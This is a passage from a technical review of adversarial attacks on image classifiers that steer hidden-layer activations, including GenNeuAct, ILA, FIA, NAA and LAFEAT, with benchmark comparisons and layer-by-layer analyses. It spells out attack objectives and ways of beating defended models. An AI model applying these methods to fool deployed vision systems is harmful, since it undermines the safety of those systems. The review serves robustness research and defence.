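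The selection step uses only the order of the candidates, so two losses that rank every population the same way lead to the same search. Hidden activations can therefore help only to the extent that they rank candidates better than the output does.

Scoring is slow with a direct kernel density calculation. In a Fashion-MNIST network with 200 hidden neurons, it takes 12 million comparisons per candidate, because it compares the candidate with the activations of 60,000 training images in every neuron. For the two larger datasets, van der Blij therefore used a faster version that sorts the training activations into a limited number of bins. The probability for a neuron and a class is then the share of that class's activations in the candidate's bin, and each candidate needs only 2,000 lookups. However, an empty bin gives a probability of zero, and the formula multiplies the probabilities from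 all the neurons, so one empty bin rules out a class unless the program sets a minimum probability.

### How GenNeuAct performed

Van der Blij tested the attack on the Diabetes, Breast Cancer, Handwritten Digits and Fashion-MNIST datasets. For each dataset, she trained five networks naturally and five adversarially, and compared GenNeuAct with five other attacks. RFGSM is FGSM preceded by a small random step, and BIM is another name for I-FGSM. The table gives the average success rate over all 40 networks.

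| Attack | Average success |
|---|---|
| C&W | almost 100% |
| GenNeuAct | 79% |
| RFGSM | 64% |
| BIM | 44% |
| DeepFool | 40% |
| FGSM | 25% |

GenNeuAct came second to C&W on every dataset, and its median success rate was over 25% higher than that of RFGSM, the next method. The rates for Diabetes are hard to interpret because van der Blij divided by all the test inputs, including those the network had misclassified before the attack. These inputs made up between 29% and 40% of the Diabetes test set.

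GenNeuAct's successful examples were often far from the originals. Their mean distance was relatively high on all four datasets, and C&W generally found closer examples. In one case, GenNeuAct altered a handwritten 0 so that it was classified as a 3, where RFGSM had failed. The altered image looked a little more like a 3, but the attack had also switched on pixels that are blank in every digit.

This is partly because the loss does not penalise distance, which is limited only by the size of the mutations. One round of mutation changes about 78 of the 784 pixels in a Fashion-MNIST image and moves the image by an $L_2$ distance of roughly 0.44. Van der Blij recommends adding a separate distance term, as in C&W.

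Adversarial training usually made the attack less successful. The table shows how much the average success rate and mean $L_2$ distance changed from the naturally trained networks to the adversarially trained ones.

| Dataset | GenNeuAct: success | GenNeuAct: distance | RFGSM: success | C&W: success | C&W: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | −0.265 | +0.033 | −0.153 | 0.000 | +0.050 |
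| Breast Cancer | −0.016 | +0.095 | −0.290 | 0.000 | +0.016 |
| Handwritten Digits | −0.424 | +0.051 | −0.422 | 0.000 | +0.058 |
| Fashion-MNIST | −0.086 | +0.030 | −0.077 | 0.000 | +0.082 |

On Breast Cancer, adversarial training lowered GenNeuAct's success rate by only 0.016, but the attack's mean distance rose by 0.095, the largest increase of any attack on any of the four datasets. GenNeuAct seems to have kept its success rate by making larger changes, which an attack with a fixed budget can't do. On Digits, its success rate fell as much as that of RFGSM, which doesn't target hidden activations, so the fall there doesn't need an explanation specific to activations.

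Van der Blij nevertheless suggests an explanation, based on a small Iris network. Adversarial training moved some activations to the far side of their own class's peak, away from the other classes. A search that tries to leave the peak might then go the wrong way and get stuck. With the simplified Iris densities, however, her loss would not send the search the wrong way. An activation of 7 favours the third species by about 1,800 to 1, and moving further away to 8 raises the odds to about 36,000 to 1, which lowers the loss. But the loss can already be so close to −1 that a large move in the right direction barely improves it visibly. Real densities have irregular shapes, so her explanation may still hold for some neurons.

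### Whether the activations made the difference

GenNeuAct differs from the gradient attacks both in using hidden activations and in searching with a genetic algorithm. To find out which difference matters, one would run the same genetic search on the same networks, once with the activation loss and once with the output loss. Van der Blij's experiments don't include this comparison.

Her illustrations suggest that the search method could matter a good deal. She compared a gradient attack with a genetic algorithm on a few Iris flowers, using the same loss for both. The genetic algorithm explored more of the input space and found an adversarial example sooner. In another small demonstration, on 30 people from the Diabetes data, GenNeuAct succeeded 18 times and FGSM 12 times, but the two methods differed in both loss and search.

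The nearest substitute for the missing comparison is an earlier attack that she cites as a model for her own. Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *GenAttack*, also ran a genetic algorithm with a population of six, but scored each candidate $x'$ only on the network's output probabilities:

$$\log p_t(x')-\log\sum_{c\neq t}p_c(x').$$

Here $t$ is the class the attacker wants. The attack reached this class for 100% of MNIST images with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.30, and for 96.5% of CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 0.05. These targeted attacks are harder than GenNeuAct's untargeted ones, so a small genetic search can do well without using hidden activations.

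This isn't a proper control, because Alzantot and colleagues attacked other networks and let the search run much longer. Their median successful attack took 996 queries on MNIST and 804 on CIFAR-10, with a limit of 100,000, while GenNeuAct stops after about 400 candidates. Hidden activations may still make a short search more efficient.

The comparison with the gradient attacks is also flawed, because Van der Blij ran every attack with its default settings and so didn't give them equal budgets. FGSM changes every coordinate by the same fixed amount, and its mean distance hardly varied between natural and adversarial training. Its low success rate may be due more to that default than to the method. Van der Blij's own results for C&W show how much settings matter. She varied the constant $c$, which balances success against distance. The attack barely worked at the lowest setting, and both success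 and distance rose as $c$ increased. A fair test would compare the attacks' success rates at the same distance.

C&W provides the strongest evidence that hidden activations weren't necessary. It uses only the logits, yet it succeeded almost every time, which left little room for an activation-based attack to achieve a higher success rate on these networks. Such an attack could still have been faster or made smaller changes, but GenNeuAct generally made larger changes than C&W, and van der Blij calls it too slow to compete with most of the other attacks. She notes that her program was not written for speed and that the C&W implementation was also slow.

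All her networks were also small and fully connected, with two hidden layers of 15 to 100 neurons each. It's unclear whether combining single-neuron densities would work as well in a large convolutional network, where many more neurons duplicate one another.

The evidence for the Activation Attack and the Feature Distribution Attack is stronger, because it comes from comparing objectives under the same budget and with similar optimisers. The gains were in transfer to unseen models, where the output loss does badly. Van der Blij tested only networks that the attacker could inspect, where the output loss already works very well.

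Earlier methods had already used intermediate network information to guide the search for adversarial examples, although her thesis describes GenNeuAct as the first work, to her knowledge, to do so. Sabour and colleagues posted their method in November 2015, and the Activation Attack followed in 2019, two years before the thesis. The Feature Distribution Attack, published a year before the thesis, had also imitated a class distribution in a hidden layer. GenNeuAct differs from these methods by combining the densities of single neurons from all the hidden layers and searching without gradients.

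## Disrupting activations to fool unseen models

The Activation Attack moves an input's activations towards a class the attacker has chosen. Disruption instead moves them away from their original values, and any wrong label counts as success. Researchers have developed it mainly for untargeted attacks on models they can't inspect.

### Why disturbed features might transfer

Attacks on the output loss, such as I-FGSM, often overfit the surrogate. In *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021) offer an explanation based on features, the patterns that neurons respond to. A classifier learns any feature that improves its accuracy. Some features come from the object itself, such as the shape of a dog's ears, and others are faint regularities that only that model uses. An attack on the output loss can succeed by exploiting either kind. But models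 trained on similar photographs should all respond to ears, so an attack that disrupts the surrogate's response to ears has a good chance of disrupting the target model's too.

Middle layers seem a natural place to look for shared features because they come after the layers that detect simple textures and before those that fit the surrogate's own class boundaries. But they also contain features specific to the surrogate, so this argument supports disturbing only the shared features.

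*Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026) draws a similar lesson from attacks on edges, textures and the regions that models attend to. It concludes that perturbations of basic visual features generalise better than perturbations that exploit one model's decision boundaries. The published attacks it compares differ in many other ways, so this pattern is weak evidence about why some generalise better.

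### Distance from the original

The simplest form of disruption maximises the distance between the new activations and the old ones. A small network shows what can go wrong. It has one input, $u$, which starts at 0 and may move by up to 0.1 in either direction, and two hidden neurons:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(1+u),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(0.1+3u).$$

The score of the true class is $h_1+0.5\,h_2$, and the only other class always scores 1.

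| | $u=-0.1$ | $u=0$ | $u=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | (0.9, 0) | (1, 0.1) | (1.1, 0.4) |
| Distance from the original | 0.14 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Score of the true class | 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.3 |

The largest disturbance is at $u=0.1$, where the network is more confident of the right answer than before, so the attack should have gone in the opposite direction. The gradient of the squared distance is also zero at the original input, so something else has to supply the first step.

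Transferable Adversarial Perturbations (TAP), from 2018, avoids the second problem by keeping the output loss. According to *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023), it was the first attack to show that a greater distance between intermediate activations can improve transfer. In simplified form, it maximises

$$J(x',y)+\lambda\sum_l \lVert f_l(x')-f_l(x)\rVert_2,$$

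together with a term that keeps the perturbation smooth. The sum covers all layers, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the distance. In the example, the output loss takes the first step, towards lower $u$. From there the distance grows in the same direction, so the attack continues to $u=-0.1$ and flips the label. A related method, NRDM, drops the output loss and maximises the distance at a single layer.

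*Boosting Adversarial Transferability for Hyperspectral Image Classification Using 3D Structure-invariant Transformation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents a variant for images that record many bands of the spectrum. The attack multiplies the original activations by a fixed factor before measuring their distance to the new ones, so lowering an activation increases the distance and raising it a little reduces it. With a factor of 2, the reference point in the example is (2, 0.2). The distance is then 1.12 at $u=-0.1$ and 0.92 at $u=0.1$, so the attack moves $u$ in the right direction. It would move $u$ in the wrong direction if lowering the activations happened to help the true class. The attack also gives more weight to channels whose activations vary more, and it keeps cross-entropy in the objective.

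### Following an existing attack

An ordinary adversarial example already contains a hint about direction, even if it transfers badly. Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, use it as a guide. Their Intermediate Level Attack (ILA) starts from an adversarial example $x'$ and looks for a better one, $x''$, within the same budget. It maximises

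$$\big(f_l(x'')-f_l(x)\big)\cdot\big(f_l(x')-f_l(x)\big).$$

The second bracket is fixed, so this amounts to maximising the projection of the new disturbance onto the old one. The new disturbance may stray from the old direction if it gains enough length. Huang and colleagues work in a hidden layer because the disturbance there can grow much longer without a larger change to the pixels, whereas the budget limits the length of the perturbation in the image.

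Suppose a first attack on the small network moves $u$ only to −0.01. The true class still has the higher score, 1.025 to 1, and the activations have changed by (−0.01, −0.03). The product is 0.004 at $u=-0.1$ and −0.01 at $u=0.1$, so ILA continues to −0.1, where the label flips. If the first attack had moved $u$ the wrong way, ILA would have continued in that direction.

As with the Activation Attack, an attacker can choose a good layer without access to the target model. Huang and colleagues ran ILA on each layer and measured how much it enlarged the original disturbance at every layer of the surrogate. The enlargement usually peaked at the attacked layer, except when that layer was one of the last few. Attacking the latest layer that still produced this peak gave the best transfer, or nearly the best.

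They explain this by comparing the guide with an estimate of the ideal direction, a perturbation that fooled all four of their test models. The angle between the two shrank with depth, so an ordinary attack is a better guide in later layers. When they used the ideal perturbation as the guide, transfer improved most in early layers, as this explanation predicts. They argue that the attack fits the surrogate too closely in the final layers because the surrogate's class boundary becomes almost perfectly linear, more so than the boundary many models would share. To test this, they added three layers to the end of a ResNet-18, and performance fell less when those layers were non-linear. This supports their account, though adding layers changes more about a network than its linearity.

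### Suppressing the activations that support the prediction

ILA borrows its direction from another attack. The Feature Disruptive Attack, or FDA, instead guesses from the activations themselves which ones support the prediction. (It has no connection with the Feature Distribution Attack, which has the same initials.) Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019), in *FDA*, treat a neuron as supporting the prediction if its activation on the original image is above a threshold $c$, the average over all channels at the same position. At each layer, the attack tries to raise

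$$\log\big\lVert\{f_l(x')_j : f_l(x)_j<c\}\big\rVert_2-\log\big\lVert\{f_l(x')_j : f_l(x)_j>c\}\big\rVert_2.$$

This strengthens the quiet neurons and weakens the active ones, and the attack adds up the result over every layer with a non-linear function.

In the small network, the average activation is 0.55, so FDA treats $h_1$ as supporting the prediction and $h_2$ as opposing it. FDA therefore tries to raise the ratio of $h_2$ to $h_1$. This ratio starts at 0.1, falls to 0 at $u=-0.1$ and rises to 0.36 at $u=0.1$, so the attack increases $u$, which is the wrong direction. The rule fails here because $h_2$ supports the true class despite its low activation. Ganeshan and colleagues acknowledge that high activations don't always support the prediction, but found the rule good enough in practice.

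Besides transferring to other models, FDA was meant to corrupt the representation so badly that programs relying on it, such as caption generators, would fail too. On ResNet-152, an untargeted PGD attack moved the representation just before the logits by a cosine distance of 0.49, and FDA moved it by 0.81. On Inception-v3 the difference was much smaller, 0.51 for PGD and 0.55 for FDA. FDA therefore causes more disruption in the surrogate, but later tests suggest that more disruption often doesn't mean better transfer.

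### Weighting each neuron by its importance

Wang, Guo and colleagues replaced the guess with gradients. Their Feature Importance-aware Attack, FIA, makes $N$ copies of the image and deletes a random selection of pixels from each. For every copy it calculates the gradient of the true class's logit with respect to the activations in one layer. The average of these gradients gives each neuron a weight:

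$$w_j=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\partial z_y}{\partial f_{l,j}}\big(x\odot M_n\big),\qquad L(x')=\sum_j w_j\,f_{l,j}(x').$$

Here $M_n$ is a random mask of zeros and ones, $\odot$ multiplies it with the image pixel by pixel, and $Z$ scales the weights to length one. The attack minimises $L$ with MI-FGSM, lowering activations with positive weights and raising those with negative weights. Wang, Guo and colleagues expect the object's features to persist when some pixels are deleted, while signals specific to the surrogate vary between masked copies and cancel out.

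In the small network, without scaling, the gradient of the true class's score gives weights of 1 and 0.5. $L$ is 1.05 at the start, 1.3 at $u=0.1$ and 0.9 at $u=-0.1$. The attack minimizes $L$, so it moves to $u=-0.1$, which flips the label. Plain distance and FDA both gave the opposite direction.

$L$ here is identical to the true class's score, which points to something general. If there are no masks, the chain rule gives, at the original image,

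$$\nabla_x\sum_j\frac{\partial z_y}{\partial f_{l,j}}\,f_{l,j}(x)=\nabla_x z_y(x).$$

Without the masks, FIA's first step is the same step an attacker would take to lower the true logit directly. FIA differs from that attack only in that it averages the weights over altered copies of the image and keeps them fixed while the image changes. If FIA transfers better than an attack on the logit, the reason must be one of these changes, rather than the use of a hidden layer alone.

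The Neuron Attribution-based Attack (NAA) uses different weights. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks*, object that gradients at the original image can be close to zero even for an important neuron, because the score has levelled off. They turn to conductance, the attribution method that follows a path from a baseline to the input. Calculating it exactly for every neuron in a layer would take nearly a million gradients at each step of the path. They assume that the gradients before and after the layer are uncorrelated along the path, which reduces this to one gradient per step:

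$$A_j(x')\approx\big(f_{l,j}(x')-f_{l,j}(0)\big)\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n}\frac{\partial z_y}{\partial f_{l,j}}\Big(\frac{m}{n}\,x\Big).$$

The baseline is a black image, so the copies $\frac{m}{n}x$ are darkened versions of the photograph. In its simplest form, NAA minimises the sum of these attributions. The term $f_{l,j}(0)$ is constant and doesn't affect the gradient, so apart from scaling, the objective is the same as FIA's, with darkened copies in place of masked ones. Zhang and colleagues' objection to FIA is weaker than it sounds, since FIA doesn't rely on the gradient at the original image alone. NAA can also treat positive and negative attributions differently.

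### The original results

Zhang and colleagues compared most of these attacks under the same conditions. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded when Inception-v3 was the surrogate. The defended model in the last column is an Inception-v3 trained partly on adversarial examples generated with other models.

| Attack | Inception-v3 (surrogate) | Inception-v4 | ResNet-v2 | Defended Inception-v3 |
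|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 100.0 | 41.1 | 32.7 | 16.0 |
| NRDM | 90.9 | 61.3 | 50.8 | 9.8 |
| FDA | 81.3 | 42.9 | 35.4 | 8.9 |
| FIA | 98.3 | 83.2 | 71.6 | 36.1 |
| NAA | 98.1 | 85.0 | 77.1 | 50.5 |

NRDM, which uses plain distance, helped against ordinary models but did worse than the output loss against the defended one. Weighting the neurons roughly doubled MI-FGSM's success rate on ordinary models. NAA's advantage over FIA was largest on the defended model.

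The figures for the weaker attacks are less reliable. Zhang and colleagues report that FDA, using a ResNet surrogate, fooled Inception-v3 83.9% of the time, slightly more often than FIA. Wang, Guo and colleagues report only 60.7% for FDA with a ResNet-152 surrogate. The two papers' figures for MI-FGSM and for FIA differ by about three points or less, so the gap in FDA's results probably comes from how each team set it up.

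ILA's results come from a different setting, CIFAR-10 with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.015. Huang and colleagues compared 20 steps of I-FGSM on a ResNet-18 with ten steps of I-FGSM followed by ten of ILA. Adding ILA lowered DenseNet-121's accuracy under attack from 45.8% to 27.7%, and GoogLeNet's from 58.6% to 35.8%. ILA made less difference when they started from MI-FGSM, because momentum had already lowered the two accuracies to 35.1% and 45.1%. ILA reduced them further to 30.4% and 37.7%.

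A comparison on ImageNet also favoured ILA over TAP, with Inception-v4's accuracy at 16.3% after ILA and 21.5% after TAP. ILA started from TAP's own examples, so the result shows that ILA can improve on TAP but gives little evidence about which is better alone. Huang and colleagues also had to write their own version of TAP because its code was not public.

### The same attacks in a common benchmark

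The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, which supplied the earlier transfer figures for MI-FGSM, compares these attacks under identical settings. Each attack again uses ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255, and takes ten steps on each of 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs. The 13 models tested are the surrogate, seven other ordinary classifiers and five defences. The published averages include the surrogate, which almost every attack fools, so the last column excludes it. RPA is a variant of FIA that deletes patches of various sizes instead of single pixels.

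| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Published average | Average without surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 38.3 | 33.1 |
| ILA | 68.7 | 33.4 | 12.8 | 37.7 | 34.5 |
| FIA | 71.2 | 40.2 | 12.6 | 38.6 | 36.2 |
| NAA | 61.6 | 38.2 | 19.5 | 40.5 | 36.9 |
| RPA | 85.8 | 76.3 | 35.9 | 59.5 | 57.3 |
| P2FA | 97.9 | 84.0 | 43.7 | 69.3 | 66.8 |
| BFA | 94.1 | 84.8 | 52.7 | 71.6 | 68.9 |

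The published averages for ILA and FIA are about two points lower than the individual results imply, so the last column is more reliable. By either measure, ILA, FIA and NAA barely improve on MI-FGSM. TAP, the oldest of the group, beats all three with a published average of 47.9%.

ILA's small gain is unsurprising, since it added little to MI-FGSM in the original experiments. The results for FIA and NAA are harder to explain. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, Wang, Guo and colleagues found that FIA raised the success rate on Inception-v3 from 57.2% to 85.3%. In the benchmark, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, FIA raises the success rate from 37.4% to 40.2%.

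The original gain appeared again when Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) reran the comparison with ResNet-152 in *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability*. They got 52.6% for MI-FGSM and 80.6% for FIA. Some of these researchers also worked on the benchmark.

The benchmark's settings must therefore matter. It uses a different ResNet and smaller images. Wang and colleagues also recommend the newer published ResNet weights, which were trained with stronger data augmentation and are more robust. The choice of layer could matter too. When Luo and colleagues attacked successively deeper layers of Inception-v3, success rose at first and then dropped sharply. Neither paper tests these explanations against each other.

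RPA has the same objective as FIA and changes only the masks. In Luo and colleagues' tests with ResNet-152, this change raised success on Inception-v3 by less than one point, from 80.6% to 81.4%, but in the benchmark it raised success by 36 points. FIA's poor result in the benchmark therefore probably reflects its settings with this surrogate as much as the idea behind it. NAA fooled its own surrogate only 84.7% of the time, compared with 98.2% for the ResNet in the original paper, which also suggests that the settings suited the surrogate poorly.

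### What the better attacks changed

BFA, the Blackbox Feature-driven Attack, has the highest average of any activation-level objective in the benchmark. It keeps FIA's weighted sum but takes its gradients from the intermediate images that an iterative attack produces. Its loss also treats positive and negative weights separately. According to Wang and colleagues, BFA suppresses features specific to the surrogate and strengthens those that transfer. One plausible reason is that an ordinary attack destroys the surrogate-specific features first, so gradients from the intermediate images reflect the other features that support the true class.

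P2FA, the Pixel2Feature Attack, directly changes the activations several times, guided by their importance, and then searches for pixels that would produce the result. This search resembles copying a guide image's activations, except that the target activations don't come from a real image. P2FA is slightly better than BFA on convolutional networks such as VGG-16, and clearly worse on ViT. The benchmark doesn't test the parts of either attack separately, so it's unclear which change made the difference.

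Luo and colleagues do include such a test for their method, SAFER. SAFER keeps FIA's objective but alters the copies in two ways before calculating the weights. It divides each copy into 25 blocks and replaces about a tenth of them with blocks from images of other classes. It then converts the copy into a frequency spectrum and adds a faint, rotated version of that spectrum to the original. Replacing blocks disturbs the picture's content, while mixing frequencies also disturbs fine textures and edges, on which convolutional networks rely heavily.

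With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, MI-FGSM fooled Inception-v4 41.8% of the time in this test. SAFER raised this to 69.7% with weights from block-mixed copies, 78.9% with weights from frequency-mixed copies, and 86.5% with both. All three versions of SAFER use the same objective, so the differences between them come entirely from the copies it averages over. This fits what the chain rule implies about FIA, that the averaging matters more than using a hidden layer.

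Luo and colleagues found smaller gains over earlier activation-level attacks. In their main comparison, SAFER succeeded against Inception-v4 87.2% of the time, compared with 83.3% for FIA and 82.9% for NAA. Against Swin-T, a vision transformer, SAFER succeeded 59.0% of the time and NAA 54.3%. Some defences were effective against all of these attacks. NRP, which tries to remove perturbations before classification, reduced the success rate to 6.8% for SAFER and 2.5% for MI-FGSM. The 2026 benchmark doesn't include SAFER, so there is no direct comparison with BFA and P2FA.

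### Better routes to transfer

Activation-level objectives do not produce the most transferable attacks in the benchmark. Wang and colleagues sort untargeted attacks into six kinds, and the table shows the best attack of each kind.

| What the attack changes | Best attack | Published average |
|---|---|---|
| The images on which it calculates gradients | OPS | 91.2 |
| The surrogate model | DRA | 86.4 |
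| The use of gradients | MEF | 77.5 |
| A generator that makes the perturbations | LTP | 75.1 |
| The number of surrogates | MBA | 74.1 |
| The objective | BFA | 71.6 |

OPS applies random transformations and perturbations before calculating gradients, and DRA retrains the surrogate so that its gradients better reflect the distribution of the data. OPS's lead over BFA is widest on ViT, the model BFA fools least often. OPS fools ViT 90.6% of the time, compared with 52.7% for BFA.

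Wang and colleagues warn against reading too much into comparisons between kinds of attack. MBA has an advantage because it attacks four surrogates and its average includes all four. Many recent methods also calculate gradients on numerous altered copies of an image, and the averages are not adjusted for the extra computation.

These kinds of attack also overlap. LTP trains its generator to maximise the distance between clean and adversarial activations, so it could count as an activation-level attack. It is much more successful than TAP, which also maximises distance but works on one image at a time. FIA averages over masked copies of the image, so it has much in common with attacks that transform the input.

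Attackers can combine methods, but the benchmark doesn't test combinations. In the original FIA experiments, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and VGG-16 as the target model, FIA had a success rate of 71.4%. A combined input-transformation attack called PIDIM reached 57.7%, and the two together reached 82.4%. So a weighted objective can still help an attacker who already transforms the images, although the gain may not be as large when added to OPS.

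Disrupting activations works poorly when the attacker needs a particular wrong label. BFA averages 4.3% in the targeted part of the benchmark, and it reaches the chosen class only 24.8% of the time on the surrogate itself. Clean Feature Mixup, which mixes an adversarial image's activations with those of unrelated clean images during the attack, averages 37.7%. The best method in the targeted part, an input-transformation attack called L2T, averages 56.6%.

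Wang and colleagues conclude that targeted attacks on intermediate representations consistently beat those on the logits, but their results don't support this. Of the three methods they class as attacks on intermediate representations, only Clean Feature Mixup beats simply maximising the target class's logit, which averages 14.8%. The other two average 13.3% and 11.6%.

### Attacking defended models from the inside

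Hidden activations have also helped against models that the attacker can inspect, when a defence has made the output loss a poor guide for the attack. In *LAFEAT*, Yu, Gao and Xu (2021) tested seven models whose designers had reported high robustness to PGD. They attached a small classifier, much like a probe, to an intermediate layer and ran PGD to raise that classifier's loss instead of the model's. Unlike plain distance, this objective specifies a direction in which to push the representation, away from the true class.

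For several of these models, examples made this way transferred to the model's own output and severely reduced its accuracy, even when the attack used an early block of layers. Yu and colleagues conclude that activations can vary around an input even when the loss barely changes. This resembles the problem of gradient masking in early adversarial training. Testing a defence only with attacks on the output loss may therefore overestimate its robustness.

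The full LAFEAT attack combines the losses from several layers with techniques from other attacks, including momentum, a schedule of step sizes and a separate attempt for each wrong class. It matched the best result at the time on a public leaderboard for attacks on TRADES, an adversarially trained model for CIFAR-10. This is a weaker result than the one for the seven models, because other attacks had already found about as many adversarial examples on TRADES. Yu and colleagues also report that LAFEAT needed much less computation than its rivals.

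Disrupting hidden activations helps an attacker far less when the target is a defended model they cannot access. The 2026 benchmark includes one adversarially trained model, which misclassified 40.6% of the images after MI-FGSM altered them using the ResNet-50 surrogate. BFA raised this to 44.6% and P2FA to 43.9%, while OPS reached 60.9% and DRA 70.8%.

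## How adversarial inputs change activations from layer to layer

An ordinary attack targets only the output loss, but its effect on the hidden layers matters to a defender. If the hidden layers represent a dog while the network predicts "car", the mismatch could reveal the attack. A defender can't detect the attack this way if the hidden layers all represent a car too.

A feed-forward network computes its label layer by layer, so an input change that flips the label must also change the activations at every layer. Experiments can show how large the change is at each layer and whether the changed activations resemble those of the wrong class.

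### Measuring the change

The centroid of a class at a layer is the average representation of its training images, like the class means in neural collapse. One can measure the distance from an attacked image's representation to each centroid, or the cosine of the angle between them. Raw distances are hard to compare between layers because layers differ in scale and number of neurons.

Researchers can also predict a class from each layer's activations, by choosing the nearest class centroid or by training a linear probe. The predicted class is easy to compare across layers, but it doesn't show changes too small to alter it. Suppose a middle layer outputs two numbers, $a$ and $b$. On unmodified images, $a$ is 1 for dogs and 0 for cars, and $b$ is always close to 0. The rest of the network predicts "dog" when $a-10b$ is above 0.5. If an attack on a dog image raises $b$ from 0 to 0.06, $a-10b$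 falls to 0.4 and the network no longer predicts "dog". But the representation (1, 0.06) is still very close to the dog centroid, and a probe that relies on $a$ still predicts "dog".

A third measurement, the number of active features, needs a second network to find the features.

### Where the wrong class appears

Granda, Tuytelaars and Oramas (2020), in *Can the state of relevant neurons in a deep neural networks serve...*, studied JSMA, an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount, on a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. They combined activations from all layers into one vector per image and measured its distance to the class centroids. Adversarial images were closer to the centroid of the attacker's chosen class than images of other classes were, but not as close as that class's own clean images. This shift toward the chosen class also appeared in a small set of neurons selected for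 their relevance to the class, but not in randomly chosen neurons.

The 2024 workshop paper *Standard adversarial attacks only fool the final layer* seems to contradict this. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) describe the evidence more fully in *Ensemble everything everywhere*. They fine-tuned a ResNet-152 on CIFAR-10, trained a linear probe on each layer, and attacked the network's output on 128 images with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The probes' accuracy fell only slightly except in the very last layers, which were also the only layers where the average probability of the attacker's chosen class rose.

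Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, found a more gradual change. They attacked a ResNet-20 and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, again with a budget of 8/255. They compared each image with the class centroids after each of the ResNet-20's nine residual blocks and the ResNet-18's eight. Clean images grew steadily more similar to their own class with depth, while attacked images moved from the right class to a wrong one. They had trained the ResNet-20 until several late layers showed neural collapse, and in that network the move sped up from the first collapsed layer onward.

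Annett, Andersen and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks Through Neural Activations*, measured how far an image's activations were from the centroid of its predicted class in VGG-16 and MobileNetV2. This distance tended to shrink with depth for clean images and grow for adversarial ones, so adversarial activations seem to move away from the predicted class rather than towards it.

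### How far the findings conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study measured. Granda and colleagues combined all the layers, so a large shift in the late layers alone could have produced the pull they saw, even if activations in the early and middle layers still matched the true class.

Whether an attacked dog image counts as close to the car centroid also depends on the comparison group, because it can be closer than ordinary dog images are but further away than ordinary car images. Annett and colleagues found that the class centroids move apart with depth, so an image can get further from every centroid and still end up nearest to the wrong one. They measured distances after reducing each layer's activations to two dimensions with UMAP, which mainly preserves which points are neighbours, so the distances are only a rough guide.

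The results for ResNet-152 and the two smaller ResNets agree on the direction of change but not on how early it starts. The dataset and budget were the same, so they don't explain the difference, but depth may explain some of it. The last few layers are a small fraction of a ResNet-152, while a ResNet-18 has only eight blocks to measure. The method of reading the class probably matters too. A probe learns which directions separate the classes and can ignore the rest, whereas a change in any direction affects the similarity to a centroid. In Sun and colleagues' networks, reading the class from blocks 2, 3 and 4 gave accuracies above 35%, well above the 10% expected by chance but too low to identify the true class reliably.

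Other evidence points to the later layers. The representation of an altered MNIST digit studied by Cantareira and colleagues stayed close to that of the original digit through the second of four layers. *Analysing Adversarial Attacks with Linear Probing*, a preliminary report on models based on CLIP, found that only in later layers did attacks alter the output of probes for simple concepts such as colour. But the early layers still carry the perturbation. *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) notes that some defences work by removing noise from the image, which suggests that low-level layers may also be important.

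Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, measured the growth of the perturbation without reading a class at all. For a clean image $x$ and its altered version $x'$, they computed the change per neuron at layer $k$ and its growth at the next layer:

$$d_k=\frac{\lVert f_k(x')-f_k(x)\rVert_2^2}{D_k},\qquad A_k=\frac{d_{k+1}}{d_k},$$

where $D_k$ is the number of neurons. (A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) They set a limit on $A_k$ for each layer from harmless edits to images. Averaged over 12 combinations of dataset and model, 87.5% of attacked images exceeded the limit somewhere, compared with 3.6% of harmlessly edited ones.

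The largest $A_k$ made up 70% of the sum of all $A_k$, so the growth was concentrated at a few steps. This figure somewhat overstates the concentration, because growth multiplies from layer to layer. If three layers amplify a change by 2, 2 and 16, the last accounts for 80% of the sum but only four of the six doublings. The averages don't show whether the jumps come late in the network.

### Fooling one layer at a time

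Fort and Lakshminarayanan also attacked the probes at layers from the start, middle and end of the ResNet-152. Accuracy at the attacked layer fell to zero. Attacks on early, middle and late layers each mainly affected layers in the same part of the network. The workshop paper calls this a decoupling effect.

Each probe failed completely when it was itself attacked, so the workshop paper is too generous in suggesting that deep networks have more robust internal representations than researchers had thought. The middle layers survive an ordinary attack for much the same reason that adversarial examples often fail to transfer between classifiers. A probe on layer 27 is in effect another classifier that shares its first layers with the network, and the attacker did not take it into account.

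Decoupling also has exceptions. NRDM disturbs only one hidden layer, yet it fooled its surrogate model about 90% of the time. Crossing a single probe's boundary takes a change in only one direction, which may not affect later layers, but NRDM can disturb many directions at once. LAFEAT is harder to explain, because Yu and colleagues used it to fool full models by attacking classifiers much like probes. Those models had defences against attack, which may have coupled their layers more closely.

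### Classifying by a vote of layers

If an attack fools only the last layers, the others might outvote them. A plain average of the layers' logits doesn't achieve this, because one very confident layer can decide the result. Fort and Lakshminarayanan therefore designed a voting rule called CrossMax:

1. From each layer's logits, subtract that layer's highest logit.
2. From each class's results, subtract the highest result that any layer gives the class.
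3. For each class, take the third-highest value across the layers, and predict the class for which this is largest.

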